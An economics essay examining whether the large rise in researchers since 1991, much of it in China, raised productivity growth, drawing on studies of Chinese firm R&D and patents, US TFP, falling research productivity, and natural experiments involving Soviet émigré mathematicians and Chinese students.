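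This result is more encouraging than the fall in research productivity, but the two are compatible, because research can help the average firm that does it while each additional unit helps less. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of research, since well-run firms may be more likely to do it and would have grown faster anyway. The economists inferred TFP from sales and inputs, so a firm with a more popular brand also looks more productive. They estimate that measurement error accounts for 92 percent of the variation in TFP growth between firms, so averages over thousands of firms are usable, but the figure for any single firm is unreliable.

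To account for firms choosing whether to do research, König and colleagues built a model in which every firm tries to improve by either imitating or innovating. Imitation works only if the firm meets a more productive firm and succeeds in copying it. Innovation costs money but doesn't depend on other firms. Unproductive firms gain more from imitating because nearly every other firm is ahead of them, while the best firms have nobody to copy. In the estimated model, imitation accounts for 80 percent of TFP growth in a given year and innovation for 20 percent. Without innovation, though, growth would eventually stop because firms would run out of better firms to copy.

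They also estimated a version in which some firms report research they don't do. In that version, two thirds of the firms that report research are faking it, and the honest ones gain far more, with real research raising TFP growth by almost 12 percentage points a year at the most productive firms. But a version with no fakers, in which the government makes research more expensive for productive firms, fits the data about equally well, so the data don't show whether most of China's research firms in 2007 were faking it. The two thirds also doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' 24 percent, because it is a share of firms and theirs is a share of spending.

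### Which firms did the research

Whether a Chinese manufacturer did research depended more on its size than on its productivity, which suggests that research did not go where it was most useful. The share doing research rose only from about 12 percent in the least productive tenth of firms to 20 percent in the most productive hundredth, but it was almost half in the largest hundredth. State-owned firms were also about 20 percentage points more likely to do research than other firms with the same productivity.

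König and colleagues explain this with distortions, such as cheap credit for favoured firms, that let some firms grow larger than their productivity justifies and hold others back. A large firm has more reason to pay for research, even if it does research badly, because it can apply any improvement to more sales. A small, productive firm that can't get a loan may not find research worthwhile. The economists measured the distortions indirectly, from the gap between a firm's size and the size its productivity would predict, and they acknowledge that the method's assumptions are disputed.

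The model can simulate how long-run TFP growth would change if more firms did research, or if better-placed firms did it. In data on Taiwanese manufacturers from 1999 to 2004, attempts to innovate succeeded about 9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent in China.

| Simulation | Firms doing research (%) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Research made dearer | 5 | 2.41 |
| China as estimated | 12.2 | 3.56 |
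| Research made cheaper | 20 | 4.42 |
| All firms do research | 100 | 3.80 |
| Half the distortions | 15.8 | 4.70 |
| Taiwan's success rates and costs | 12.2 | 6.03 |

Raising the share of firms doing research from 5 to 12 percent adds 1.15 points of growth, and raising it from 12 to 20 percent adds another 0.86. Beyond some point, adding research firms reduces growth, because firms that should be copying others are trying to invent. Halving the distortions produces more growth than enlarging the research sector, with fewer firms doing research. König, Song and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Innovation versus imitation*, a summary of the work, that further stimulating research spending is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to sustain growth.

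The simulation's result for all firms doing research depends on one estimate, that a firm learns almost nothing from others while it innovates. Many economists think the opposite, that a firm needs its own engineers to understand what competitors have done. The simulation is still relevant because the share of listed firms doing research rose from 40 percent in the 2000s to 91 percent in the 2010s, according to Boeing and Hünermund. Listed firms are larger and probably closer to the frontier than the average manufacturer, so more of them should do research, but nine in ten seems too many.

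König and colleagues also say that predicting permanently faster growth is probably too optimistic for a country that is still catching up. In an alternative version of their model, China learns from the leading economy and its growth eventually falls to the leader's rate. Halving the distortions then raises China's eventual TFP from 46 to 81 percent of the leader's. Better use of research would then mostly help China catch up rather than advance the frontier.

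### Patents during the subsidised surge

Chinese firms also took out many patents, and in 2011 China overtook the United States and Japan in the number of applications. The growth in research alone would not explain this. Hu and Jefferson, cited by König and colleagues, found that large and medium-sized Chinese firms in the late 1990s had about 3 percent more patents for every 10 percent more research, compared with 6 to 10 percent in American and European firms. A study of 1998 to 2012 found much the same. At that rate, a sevenfold increase in research would less than double the number of patents.

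Subsidies are a more likely cause of the rise in patenting. Government agencies gave firms tax breaks and cash for owning patents, and *China's Patent Explosion and Its Quality Implications* finds that these policies contributed significantly to the growth in both applications and approvals. It also finds that average quality fell by several measures after the policies were adopted. By contrast, *China's Patent Subsidy Policy and its Impacts on Invention and Patent Quality*, by Wu, Lin and Wu, finds that subsidies were associated with higher technological quality and had no significant effect on economic quality in provincial data from 1995 to 2010.

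Some of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. China grants invention patents (which resemble ordinary American patents), design patents, and utility models (which protect small improvements and have to meet a lower standard of inventiveness). Wu and colleagues looked only at invention patents, and their data ended in 2010. According to *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents*, a law review article, most of the low-quality patents were utility models.

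Average patent quality can fall without firms inventing less. If subsidies raise applications by half and all the extra ones are worthless, average quality falls by a third while the number of good patents stays the same. There is also some evidence that Chinese invention patents helped to identify the firms whose research succeeded. In König and colleagues' data, firms that did research and applied successfully for invention patents between 2007 and 2012 had faster TFP growth than research firms that did not, and the gap was widest among the most productive firms. The firms without patents may have been unlucky rather than dishonest, however.

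Guan (2025), in *Coordinated Patents*, a law journal article on patenting under state direction, is more worried about the whole system. Guan argues that it produces patent thickets, in which overlapping rights make it hard to sell a product without many licences, and weakens market signals about which inventions are worth pursuing. As remedies, Guan considers either reducing government incentives or keeping them with stricter quality control.

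The government has since moved towards the first, announcing that it would phase out all patent subsidies, according to IIPLA's *China Moves to Eliminate Patent Subsidies Amid Shift Toward Quality Over Quantity*. Chinese firms' filings then fell, and Managing IP, a trade magazine for patent lawyers, reports in *Data* that local lawyers expect the drop at the major patent offices to continue for years. If firms stop applying once they have to pay the full cost, the patents they give up were probably worth less to them than the fees.

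## Whether productivity at the technological frontier grew faster

Much of Chinese firms' growth came from adopting foreign technology, so their accounts are weak evidence about progress at the frontier. The United States and other countries already close to the frontier in 1990 provide better evidence, because they had less to copy and a new idea should eventually raise their productivity wherever it came from.

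### Productivity growth since 1990

The table shows Jones's 2023 figures for TFP growth in American private business alongside the average size of the world's research workforce in each period, calculated from the counts given earlier.

| | 1990–2003 | 2003–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers worldwide, average (millions) | about 4.7 | about 8.0 |
| American TFP growth (% a year) | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Growth if it had been proportional to researchers (% a year) | 1.1 | 1.9 |

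Research productivity by this measure fell by about two thirds. Growth itself also slowed, and by 2022 American TFP was about 9 percent lower than it would have been at the earlier pace.

The choice of periods matters, because American productivity grew unusually fast from about 1996 to 2004. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) cites the economist Robert Gordon's view that these years were a temporary blip, and that growth will at best return to its slower pace of 1973 to 1996. In the paper's own figures, total factor productivity grew more slowly between 2000 and 2014 than during the boom and about as fast as in the 1980s, so neither comparison shows a lasting acceleration.

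China probably had little to do with the boom or its end. Its research workforce was still fairly small in 2000, and much of the work was catch-up. American growth slowed just as China began hiring many more researchers, but the hiring probably didn't cause the slowdown. China's added researchers were predicted to raise growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to offset a slowdown of half a point.

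Growth did not speed up in other rich countries either. Productivity growth in advanced economies began to slow about fifty years ago, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, well before China did much research. Jones points out that TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades, which a loss of knowledge cannot explain. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, reports that Miyagawa and Ishikawa compared research with TFP growth in a range of countries and industries from 1996 to 2015 and found that research productivity had generally declined, with some exceptions.

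### Research effort and American growth since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed rate of growth, as models like Romer's assume. For output, they used the average growth of American TFP in each decade from the 1930s to the 1990s and in 2000 to 2014. For input, they used investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. They divided that investment by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get an effective number of researchers.

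Research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Research productivity would have fallen 23-fold even if TFP growth had held steady, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth rose by a larger proportion than research effort.

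These figures assume no duplication between researchers (λ = 1). Adjusting for duplication by halving the growth rate of research effort, which Bloom and colleagues call an extreme adjustment, would make effort rise about 5-fold, and research productivity would still fall about 8-fold. The measure of effort also leaves out foreign research, although American firms use foreign ideas. Since 1991 the number of researchers has grown faster worldwide than in the United States, so including foreign researchers would make the recent fall in research productivity larger.

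Computer chips allow a cleaner comparison, because Bloom and colleagues could count the research of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers from around the world. That research rose 18-fold. If growth were strictly proportional to research, chip density should have grown 18 times as fast, but its growth rate held steady. Companies such as IBM and Samsung also make other things, so it was hard to decide which of their research to count. The estimated fall in research productivity ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on what was counted.

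### How much growth the added research supplied

Added researchers can contribute a lot to growth even when the growth rate stays steady. Jones shows this by breaking down the growth of American income per person since 1950, which averaged about 2 percent a year.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More years of schooling | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of workers and capital | 0.3 |
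| Rising share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Growing population | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Schooling rose by a little under a year per decade during the twentieth century. A year of schooling raises earnings by 5 to 7 percent, so this added about 0.5 points a year to growth. The share of the population in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent, mainly because more women took jobs, which added 0.2 points. Capital per unit of output hardly changed, so it added almost nothing. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

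Jones attributes 0.3 points a year to better allocation, based on an estimate of how much weaker discrimination against women and Black Americans added to growth between 1960 and 2010. That leaves 1.0 point for new ideas. Jones assumes that γ is 1/3, so the growing labour force supplies 0.3 points of this, and the other 0.7 must come from the rising share of people in research.

The 0.7 is what remains after subtracting the earlier entries, so it changes whenever one of them does. It would be 1.0 if better allocation had contributed nothing, and 0.5 if γ were 0.5. Jones calls the exercise "back-of-the-envelope". Another study he cites found that allocation in American manufacturing got worse, though at least two thirds of that change may be measurement error.

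If the accounting is right, income would have grown by 1.3 percent a year instead of 2 if the share of people in research had stayed at its 1950 level. By 2007 the average American would have been about a third poorer. Earlier versions of the accounting stop in 1993 and 2007, and Jones chose not to extend it past the financial crisis, so it covers a period when rich countries did most of the added research. It also assumes that new ideas come from researchers and that the idea production function is right, so it estimates how much research contributed if the theory holds and is not separate evidence for the theory.

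### New medicines

New medicines measure frontier output more directly than TFP does, because each one is new to the whole world. Scannell, whose evidence Clancy summarises, found that the number of new medicines per dollar of research has fallen dramatically. The number of new medicines has therefore grown much more slowly than research spending, as with transistors and TFP.

Spending on drug research includes clinical trials, which can become more expensive without discoveries getting harder. Moving work to cheaper laboratories in China would raise the number of new medicines per dollar even if each researcher discovered no more than before. Counting new medicines also gives the fifth drug against a known target the same weight as the first. A growing Chinese share of new medicines would be stronger evidence of progress at the frontier if many of the Chinese drugs worked in a new way.

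### Ideas that are harder to find

Bloom and colleagues' own explanation is a positive β, which would follow if researchers find the easy improvements first.

Some critics think percentage growth is the wrong standard. Clancy illustrates this with American corn. From 1980 to 2008, research effort was roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to 150 bushels, so the growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call that a decline in research productivity, while the critics would say that the same effort kept producing the same gain. Aggregate research productivity still falls by the critics' measure, however. With β at 3, a 41-fold fall in research productivity implies that TFP rose about 3.4-fold, so the absolute gain in TFP per unit of research effort fell about 12-fold.

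Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a stronger criticism in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They point out that nobody in this literature observes ideas directly. Bloom and colleagues assume that ideas and output grow together and then choose β to fit, so the equation can match any period or industry. Any other cause of slow growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, would appear as a higher β.

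Even if β is the right explanation, the cause could be human institutions. Clancy lists some candidates, including companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the growing weight of citations in scientists' careers. Reforms could raise research productivity if one of these is the cause, but probably not if the cause lies in nature.

If ideas are getting harder to find, the 8 million researchers added worldwide between 1991 and 2023 kept the growth of ideas steady without speeding it up. Suppose the number of researchers had stayed at its 1991 level of 4 million instead of tripling. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the growth of ideas would have fallen from 1 percent a year to about 0.5 percent, and the stock of ideas in 2023 would have been about 11 percent smaller.

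### Researchers who are less able on average

A research workforce that grows faster than the population may have to recruit less able people. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimated how much this mattered in the United States, where the share of workers in research tripled after 1960. They defined researchers as scientists and engineers who reported research and development as their main activity in a national survey of college graduates, and used census records of occupations to extend the figures back to 1960.

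The survey followed some people over time, so Ekerdt and Wu could compare those who changed jobs with those who did not. People who left research had earned less than the researchers who stayed, and people who moved into research had earned more than the graduates who stayed in other work. If the people who switch are closest to the borderline between research and other work, then borderline researchers are less able than the average researcher, and hiring more of them lowers average ability.

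Ekerdt and Wu used these comparisons and the spread of earnings in each group to fit a model in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research. They estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Most of the fall came from the expansion of college education, since the share of graduates who became researchers went down.

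Taken literally, the estimate means that the added researchers supplied, on average, about a quarter as much ability as the average researcher of 1960. Tripling the share of workers in research while halving researchers' average ability raises total research ability per worker in the economy by only about half.

The model measures ability by earnings, but other evidence points the same way. In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compared two American surveys that followed young people starting in 1979 and 1997. Scores on an aptitude test fell and became more spread out among those who became scientists and engineers, but not among other workers. They also found that inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations for their early patents than those whose first patent came in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu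 acknowledge that experience could explain some of this gap. If inventors now need more years to learn what is already known, their early patents would be weaker even if they were just as able.

Bloom and colleagues thought their method already accounted for a fall in researchers' average ability, because weaker researchers earn less and so add less to research spending. But the method divides spending by the earnings of college graduates to get an effective number of researchers, and they accept that graduates may have become less able on average as more people went to college. In that case the wage they use rises too slowly, and research effort appears to grow too fast. Ekerdt and Wu's headcount has grown at a similar pace to the effective number of researchers, as one would expect if the method did not fully capture the fall in ability. Rising spending on equipment could have the same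 effect.

A fall in researchers' average ability lowers the estimate of β, because the useful input to research grew more slowly than the headcount. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that long-run growth would be 1.85 times the rate predicted by models that ignore this effect. The effect is temporary, since average ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising.

The next table shows what would have happened to ideas worldwide if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1991 level, under four sets of assumptions. All four start with ideas growing by 1 percent a year in 1991. In the third row, average ability falls everywhere at the American rate of about 1.2 percent a year, which lowers β to about 1.8.

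| Assumption | Idea growth in 2023, actual researchers | Idea growth in 2023, researchers frozen | Stock of ideas lost by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder ideas (λ = 1, β = 3) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11% |
| More duplication (λ = 0.5, β = 1.5) | 1.1% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Falling ability (λ = 1, β = 1.8) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 8% |
| Proportional growth (λ = 1, β = 0) | 3.0% | 1.0% | 23% |

The first three rows give almost the same growth for the world that actually happened, so we can't use the record of steady growth to choose between them. But their estimates of how much the added researchers contributed differ by up to half. The row for falling ability may be too pessimistic for China. An American university that doubles its intake may be reaching further down the same list of applicants, but when China opened its universities, it also reached talented people who had never had the chance to apply, so the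 average ability of its researchers need not have fallen.

### Ideas that go out of date sooner

More research could also make each idea lose its value sooner. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used confidential census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that a given percentage increase in research went with a larger rise in a firm's TFP over time. The return on an extra dollar of research also rose sharply, whereas it should have fallen if ideas were getting harder for firms to find.

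Ando and colleagues argue that rivals' research has also become more effective, so each firm's knowledge goes out of date faster. Suppose a company has accumulated research worth 100 and spends 20 a year on more. If a tenth of the stock becomes obsolete in a year, the stock grows by 10 percent. If a quarter does, it shrinks by 5 percent, even though the company's laboratories are as good as before. Ando and colleagues conclude that this slower accumulation has reduced research's contribution to productivity growth.

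Faster obsolescence can hold down economic growth even though each firm earns a higher return on its research. If one company sells a machine that cuts costs by 10 percent and a rival replaces it with one that cuts them by 12 percent, the rival earns its return on the whole market, but the economy gains only the additional 2 percentage points of savings. Research that mostly moves sales between firms therefore has a high private return but a low public one.

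The evidence covers only manufacturing, which has become a smaller part of American innovation. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturing's share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the late 1970s to 12 percent by the 2010s, as firms in information and professional services took its place. Ando and colleagues also infer obsolescence from their estimates rather than observing it.

If obsolescence explains why productivity growth did not accelerate, growth without the added researchers would have been closer to its actual rate than Jones's equation implies. Firms would have made fewer discoveries, but each would have stayed useful for longer. The size of this difference depends on how much of the extra research went into replacing rivals' products with slightly better ones, and the estimates do not measure that share.

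### Patents that still raise growth in an economy that slowed

Fort and colleagues asked separately whether research still produces ideas at the old rate and whether ideas still produce growth. They used patents as their measure of ideas, and linked American patents from 1977 to 2021 with census records covering nearly all private firms.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, which may explain why earlier studies, many of which relied on those companies, found a decline. Individual firms also got more patents from a given increase in research spending. At the start of the period, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 4.8 percent more. Returns still diminish steeply, because even at the later rate a firm that tripled its research spending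 would get only about 70 percent more patents.

Fort and colleagues found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link did not weaken over four decades. After they accounted for firms' patents, employment, size and age, the remaining growth that firms had in common fell, and it was low after 2002, when TFP growth slowed. Their results are evidence that discoveries still lead to growth, at least for the firms that make them.

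Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms keep many inventions secret and a patent office can start granting patents more easily over time. Fort and colleagues partly address this by counting breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, and citations from other firms. Both measures rose relative to research spending, but they end in 2011. The steady link between patents and growth is also some evidence that the average patent has not become worthless. But if the most valuable ideas were never patented, they could have become much harder to find without this showing up in the data.

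The cause of the fall in common growth is unknown. Fort and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas. This possibility is important for judging the effect of adding researchers worldwide, because American firms benefit from Chinese research mostly in this way. If that benefit has weakened, the world's total research could have done less and less for each firm even if the firm's own patents stayed as useful as ever.

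If regulation or some other cause unrelated to research slowed the economy instead, the added research offset part of the slowdown, and growth after 2003 would have been lower than 0.6 percent a year without it. This explanation is the most favourable to adding researchers, and it implies that policies outside science could raise growth as much as hiring more scientists.

### Productivity statistics that miss the progress

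TFP also changes for reasons other than technology. Clancy cites Dietrich Vollrath's work, which attributes part of the American slowdown after 2000 to people spending more of their income on services and moving house less often. If causes like these explain all of the half-point fall in TFP growth after 2003, ideas may have kept growing at the same rate as before, which is roughly what Jones's equation predicts if all the world's researchers are counted.

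Mismeasurement is a much less convincing defence of proportional growth. If American TFP growth had risen in proportion to the world's researchers after 2003, it would have been about 1.9 percent a year, and the statistics would have understated it by about 1.25 percentage points a year. By 2022 American output would have been roughly a quarter higher than recorded. The statistics probably do omit some of the benefits of free software and better medicines, but they also omitted such benefits before 2003, and an error that large would need strong evidence.

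If the statistics do miss progress, the lack of acceleration is weaker evidence that the added researchers contributed little, and growth could have been much lower without them. It would still be unclear how much of the missed progress they caused.

### Delays between research and growth

Research takes time to affect productivity because a discovery may need years of development, and firms then have to buy the new equipment and learn to use it. Recognition of important science also seems to be taking longer. Clancy calculates that the share of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine awarded for work published in the previous 20 years fell from nearly 90 percent before the 1970s to about 50 percent. This could mean that the importance of a discovery now takes longer to become clear, or that recent science has produced fewer important discoveries.

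A fixed delay between research and growth cannot explain why American growth failed to rise over eight decades. If research took 20 years to raise productivity, growth in the 1950s would depend on research in the 1930s, and growth in the 2000s on research in the 1980s. Research effort also grew several-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s, so growth should still have accelerated. The delay would have to keep lengthening to prevent this, which is itself a way for research productivity to fall.

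The delay matters much more for China, because about 60 percent of the researchers it added between 1991 and 2023 joined after 2013. If their work takes ten years to affect measured productivity, hardly any of it would have shown up by 2023, and American TFP growth through that year would have been almost the same without them.

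## Studies that follow particular groups of added researchers

World totals cannot show what would have happened after 1990 without the added researchers. Some economists have therefore studied events that suddenly changed the number of researchers much more in some fields, regions or universities than in others, using the less affected groups as the comparison. If output falls by 10 percent in a field that gained many newcomers and rises by 5 percent in a field that gained few, the estimated effect of the newcomers is a loss of about 15 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that output in the two fields would have changed by the same percentage without the event.

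The change has to be sudden because researchers usually move into fields that are already doing well. Their numbers and the field's results then rise together even if neither causes the other.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Soviet mathematics developed largely cut off from the West. Officials opened mathematicians' letters, and publishing abroad required special permission. Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the 1980s, Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one. In statistics, they published only 0.06 for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

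Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used the Soviet collapse to test how newcomers affect the people already in a field. Hardly anyone had foreseen the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their specialities with Soviet competition in mind. The émigrés were few but unusually productive. Between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré in the United States published 27 papers, compared with 7 for the average American. Émigrés came to write about 12 percent of the papers published in the United States in the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, while their share stayed below 4 percent in the ten most American fields.

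To measure exposure, the economists calculated what share of each American's papers before 1990 fell into each of 63 fields, and compared this with the Soviet shares. One measure was the ordinary correlation between the two sets of shares. Another was an index of similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ × (sum over all fields of the gap between the American's share and the Soviet share)

For example, if the Soviet shares of three fields were 50, 40 and 10 percent and an American's were 20, 30 and 50 percent, the gaps would be 30, 10 and 40 points. Half their sum is 40 points, or 0.4, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.6. The economists then tested whether the output of 29,392 American mathematicians changed more after 1992 for those with greater similarity, allowing for each person's experience and for trends common to all.

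After 1992, an American whose work had matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was uncorrelated with it. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. But the correlation was no higher than 0.63 even among the ten most prolific Americans, and it averaged 0.09 among those who supervised doctoral students. At 0.09 the predicted loss is only 0.2 papers, or 3 percent. The decline in citations was larger and held up under all three measures of overlap, while the effect on the number of papers was weak under one of them.

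Highly exposed mathematicians lost more than average. In the quarter of Americans with the highest correlation, the number of papers in the most cited tenth of their year fell by about a fifth. The few who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline but did not increase their output of highly cited papers. Mathematicians early in their careers fared worst. For those with less than ten years' experience, perfect overlap tripled the chance that they would stop publishing in any given year. Young mathematicians whose university hired an émigré were also about 10 percentage points more likely to move, usually to a department that published far less.

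### Whether total output rose

Borjas and Doran used two methods to predict how many papers American mathematicians would have published without the influx. For the 1990s, they extended each person's pre-1992 career path forward. For the longer period, they used the regression on overlap and set the effect of overlap after 1992 to zero.

| Papers a year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
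| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés in the United States | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from prediction | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the economists find no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the size of the "mathematics pie". The results for citations are similar, with a small gain well within the margin of error.

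Taken at face value, the figures for the longer period imply that about two thirds of the émigrés' papers were a net addition and one third replaced papers that Americans would have written. But the margin of error runs from a loss of about 40 papers a year to a gain of about 610, so the émigrés may have added nothing to the total, or more than their own papers. For the 1990s, even the top of the margin implies that little more than a third of the émigrés' papers were a net addition. The 1990s prediction is also uncertain, because it underestimated the output of the Americans least exposed to Soviet competition by more than a quarter and so may have missed other changes in the careers of the most exposed.

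Some benefits do not appear in these counts. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had asked everyone in America who might help with a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years. A Soviet visitor came from a community that had done a lot of work on such problems. If help of this kind raised the output of all American mathematicians equally, the regression on overlap would not detect it.

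### Posts, funds and journal pages

Other economists had expected talented newcomers to make their colleagues more productive. Borjas and Doran think American mathematicians did gain ideas from the influx, but that limits on jobs and journal space outweighed the gains. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 in departments that grant mathematics PhDs, and fell from 3,740 to 3,613 in the 82 leading departments. Adjusted for inflation, federal funding for university mathematics declined slightly during the 1990s. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the Soviet mathematicians, and all 54 refused.

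People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 percent of new faculty jobs in 1991–92. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent in 1991. An émigré with a long list of publications had an advantage over a new PhD. Young mathematicians who went to teaching colleges or Wall Street had less time for research.

Jobs were not the only limit, because mathematicians everywhere compete for pages in many of the same journals. To separate the effects of jobs and journal space, the economists repeated the analysis in 26 countries. China received no émigrés, while Israel received 122, equal to 12 percent of its existing mathematicians. The economists also measured how much each country's mathematicians published in the same journals as foreigners. Losses among mathematicians in Soviet-style fields tended to be larger where more émigrés had settled and where the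 country shared more journals with the rest of the world. These two factors accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in losses among the ten largest countries, but less than 40 percent among all 26. Ten countries are very few for this kind of analysis, so the results only modestly support the idea that both limits mattered.

A fixed number of posts can't easily explain by itself why total output did not clearly rise. If a country has 100 mathematicians who each write one paper a year, and universities create posts for 10 newcomers who each write two, output rises from 100 papers to 120. If the newcomers instead replace 10 average mathematicians, output still rises to 110, and it rises further if the people they replace had been writing less than average. The émigrés published about four times as much as the average American mathematician, so exchanging posts should have produced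 a visible gain. Some established Americans who kept their jobs must also have published less, perhaps because journals had limited space and the leading readers in their fields had limited attention.

### Larger teams in the same fields

Another possibility is that the new Soviet knowledge made research in these fields more laborious. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the growth theorist discussed earlier) has argued that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master only a smaller part of it, so researchers have to specialise and work in larger teams. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) tested this idea using the Soviet collapse, which suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to a large body of unfamiliar work.

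The 2013 working paper *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* compares subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet mathematicians had been strong with subfields where they had been weak, leaving out every paper with a Soviet author. In the Soviet-rich subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the 20 years before 1990 to 1.78 in the 20 years after, or 33 percent. In the others it rose from 1.26 to 1.55, or 23 percent. Teams in the Soviet-rich subfields were therefore 8 percent larger than if they had grown at the same rate as the others. Authors in these subfields also cited more Soviet work and published in a narrower range of fields.

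Competition for jobs might also push people to collaborate, since they can list co-authored papers on a CV as well as solo ones. To check this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals local to Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians settled, and found the same pattern. This favours the knowledge-based explanation, though Japanese mathematicians also compete for jobs abroad.

The result suggests one mechanism behind the difficulty parameter β. When the stock of knowledge grew, mathematicians put more people on each paper, so the same number of papers required more research effort. The papers may have become better, in which case the extra effort was not wasted. The result also affects the estimates of displacement, because Borjas and Doran gave every co-author full credit for a paper. If exposed Americans increasingly shared authorship, their individual contribution fell by more than the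 paper counts show.

### Chinese students and their American advisers

The émigrés' doctoral students also benefited, going on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only about 3 percent of students had an émigré adviser. Students of Americans who worked in Soviet-style fields did worse than before, and Borjas and Doran roughly calculated that the output of the average new PhD fell slightly.

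Students can also add to research while they train. Borjas, Doran and Shen (2018), in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, studied what happened to American mathematics professors after China opened up in 1978 and its students began arriving in American doctoral programmes. The newcomers were more likely than other students to work with professors of Chinese heritage. Those professors therefore had much easier access to the new students than their colleagues did, and the study uses the colleagues as its comparison group.

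Professors of Chinese heritage became more productive, and other professors became less so. Borjas and colleagues found that the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out. The students' own later work did not change the total much either, since they published about as much as the Americans in their cohort and their work was of similar quality.

The most likely explanation is that doctoral programmes have a limited number of places. If a department admits 20 students a year whatever happens in China, each Chinese student takes a place that another student would have filled, and an adviser who gains a student leaves a colleague with one fewer. If the new students are as good as the others, this changes who writes the papers but leaves the number of papers about the same. The comparison relies on the strong assumption that the two groups of professors differ only in their access to Chinese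 students. Even though the point estimates cancel exactly, there could still be a moderate gain or loss overall.

### China's university expansion

China's government began rapidly expanding its universities in 1999. Annual enrolment rose from 1 million to 9.6 million by 2020, according to *The Ripple Effects of China's College Expansion on American Universities*. The first of the larger classes reached the labour market in 2003, so economists can date the jump in the supply of graduates to that year.

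Che and Zhang (2018), in *Human Capital, Technology Adoption and Firm Performance*, compared industries that use a lot of educated labour with industries that use less, before and after 2003. TFP accelerated more in the industries that depended on graduates. These industries also sped up their adoption of new technology, measured partly by imports of advanced technology. China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, so any comparison around 2003 has to separate the effects of the supply of graduates from those of freer trade.

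Studies that compare places instead of industries point the same way. Feng and Xia (2018) compared more than 20,000 large manufacturers across cities where the government had raised university enrolment quotas by different amounts. Where the number of graduates grew more, firms that relied on skilled workers invested more in capital and research and hired more workers. Feng and Xia found no sign that the graduates merely took other people's jobs in those firms.

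*College Expansion, Trade, and Innovation* (Ma 2024) estimates the effect of the college expansion for the whole country. Manufacturers' innovation rose considerably once the extra graduates arrived, especially among exporters, which had a larger market over which to spread the cost of a new product. Ma built a model in which firms choose whether to export and innovate, and regions receive different numbers of graduates. In the published version, the expansion explains 72 percent of the rise in manufacturers' research intensity (research spending relative to firm size) between 2003 and 2018. An earlier draft, Ma (2020), gave 40 to 70 percent, depending on how new firms enter the market.

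The upper end of this range seems high. China introduced its large tax cut for research-intensive firms during these years, and Chen and colleagues estimated that firms in that programme relabelled about a quarter of their reported research spending. If graduates explain 72 percent of the rise, then the tax cuts, the relabelling and rising incomes can explain little of it, although some of these causes may have strengthened one another. Also, research intensity measures effort, so even a precise estimate would show that graduates enabled firms to do more research but not how much firms learned from it.

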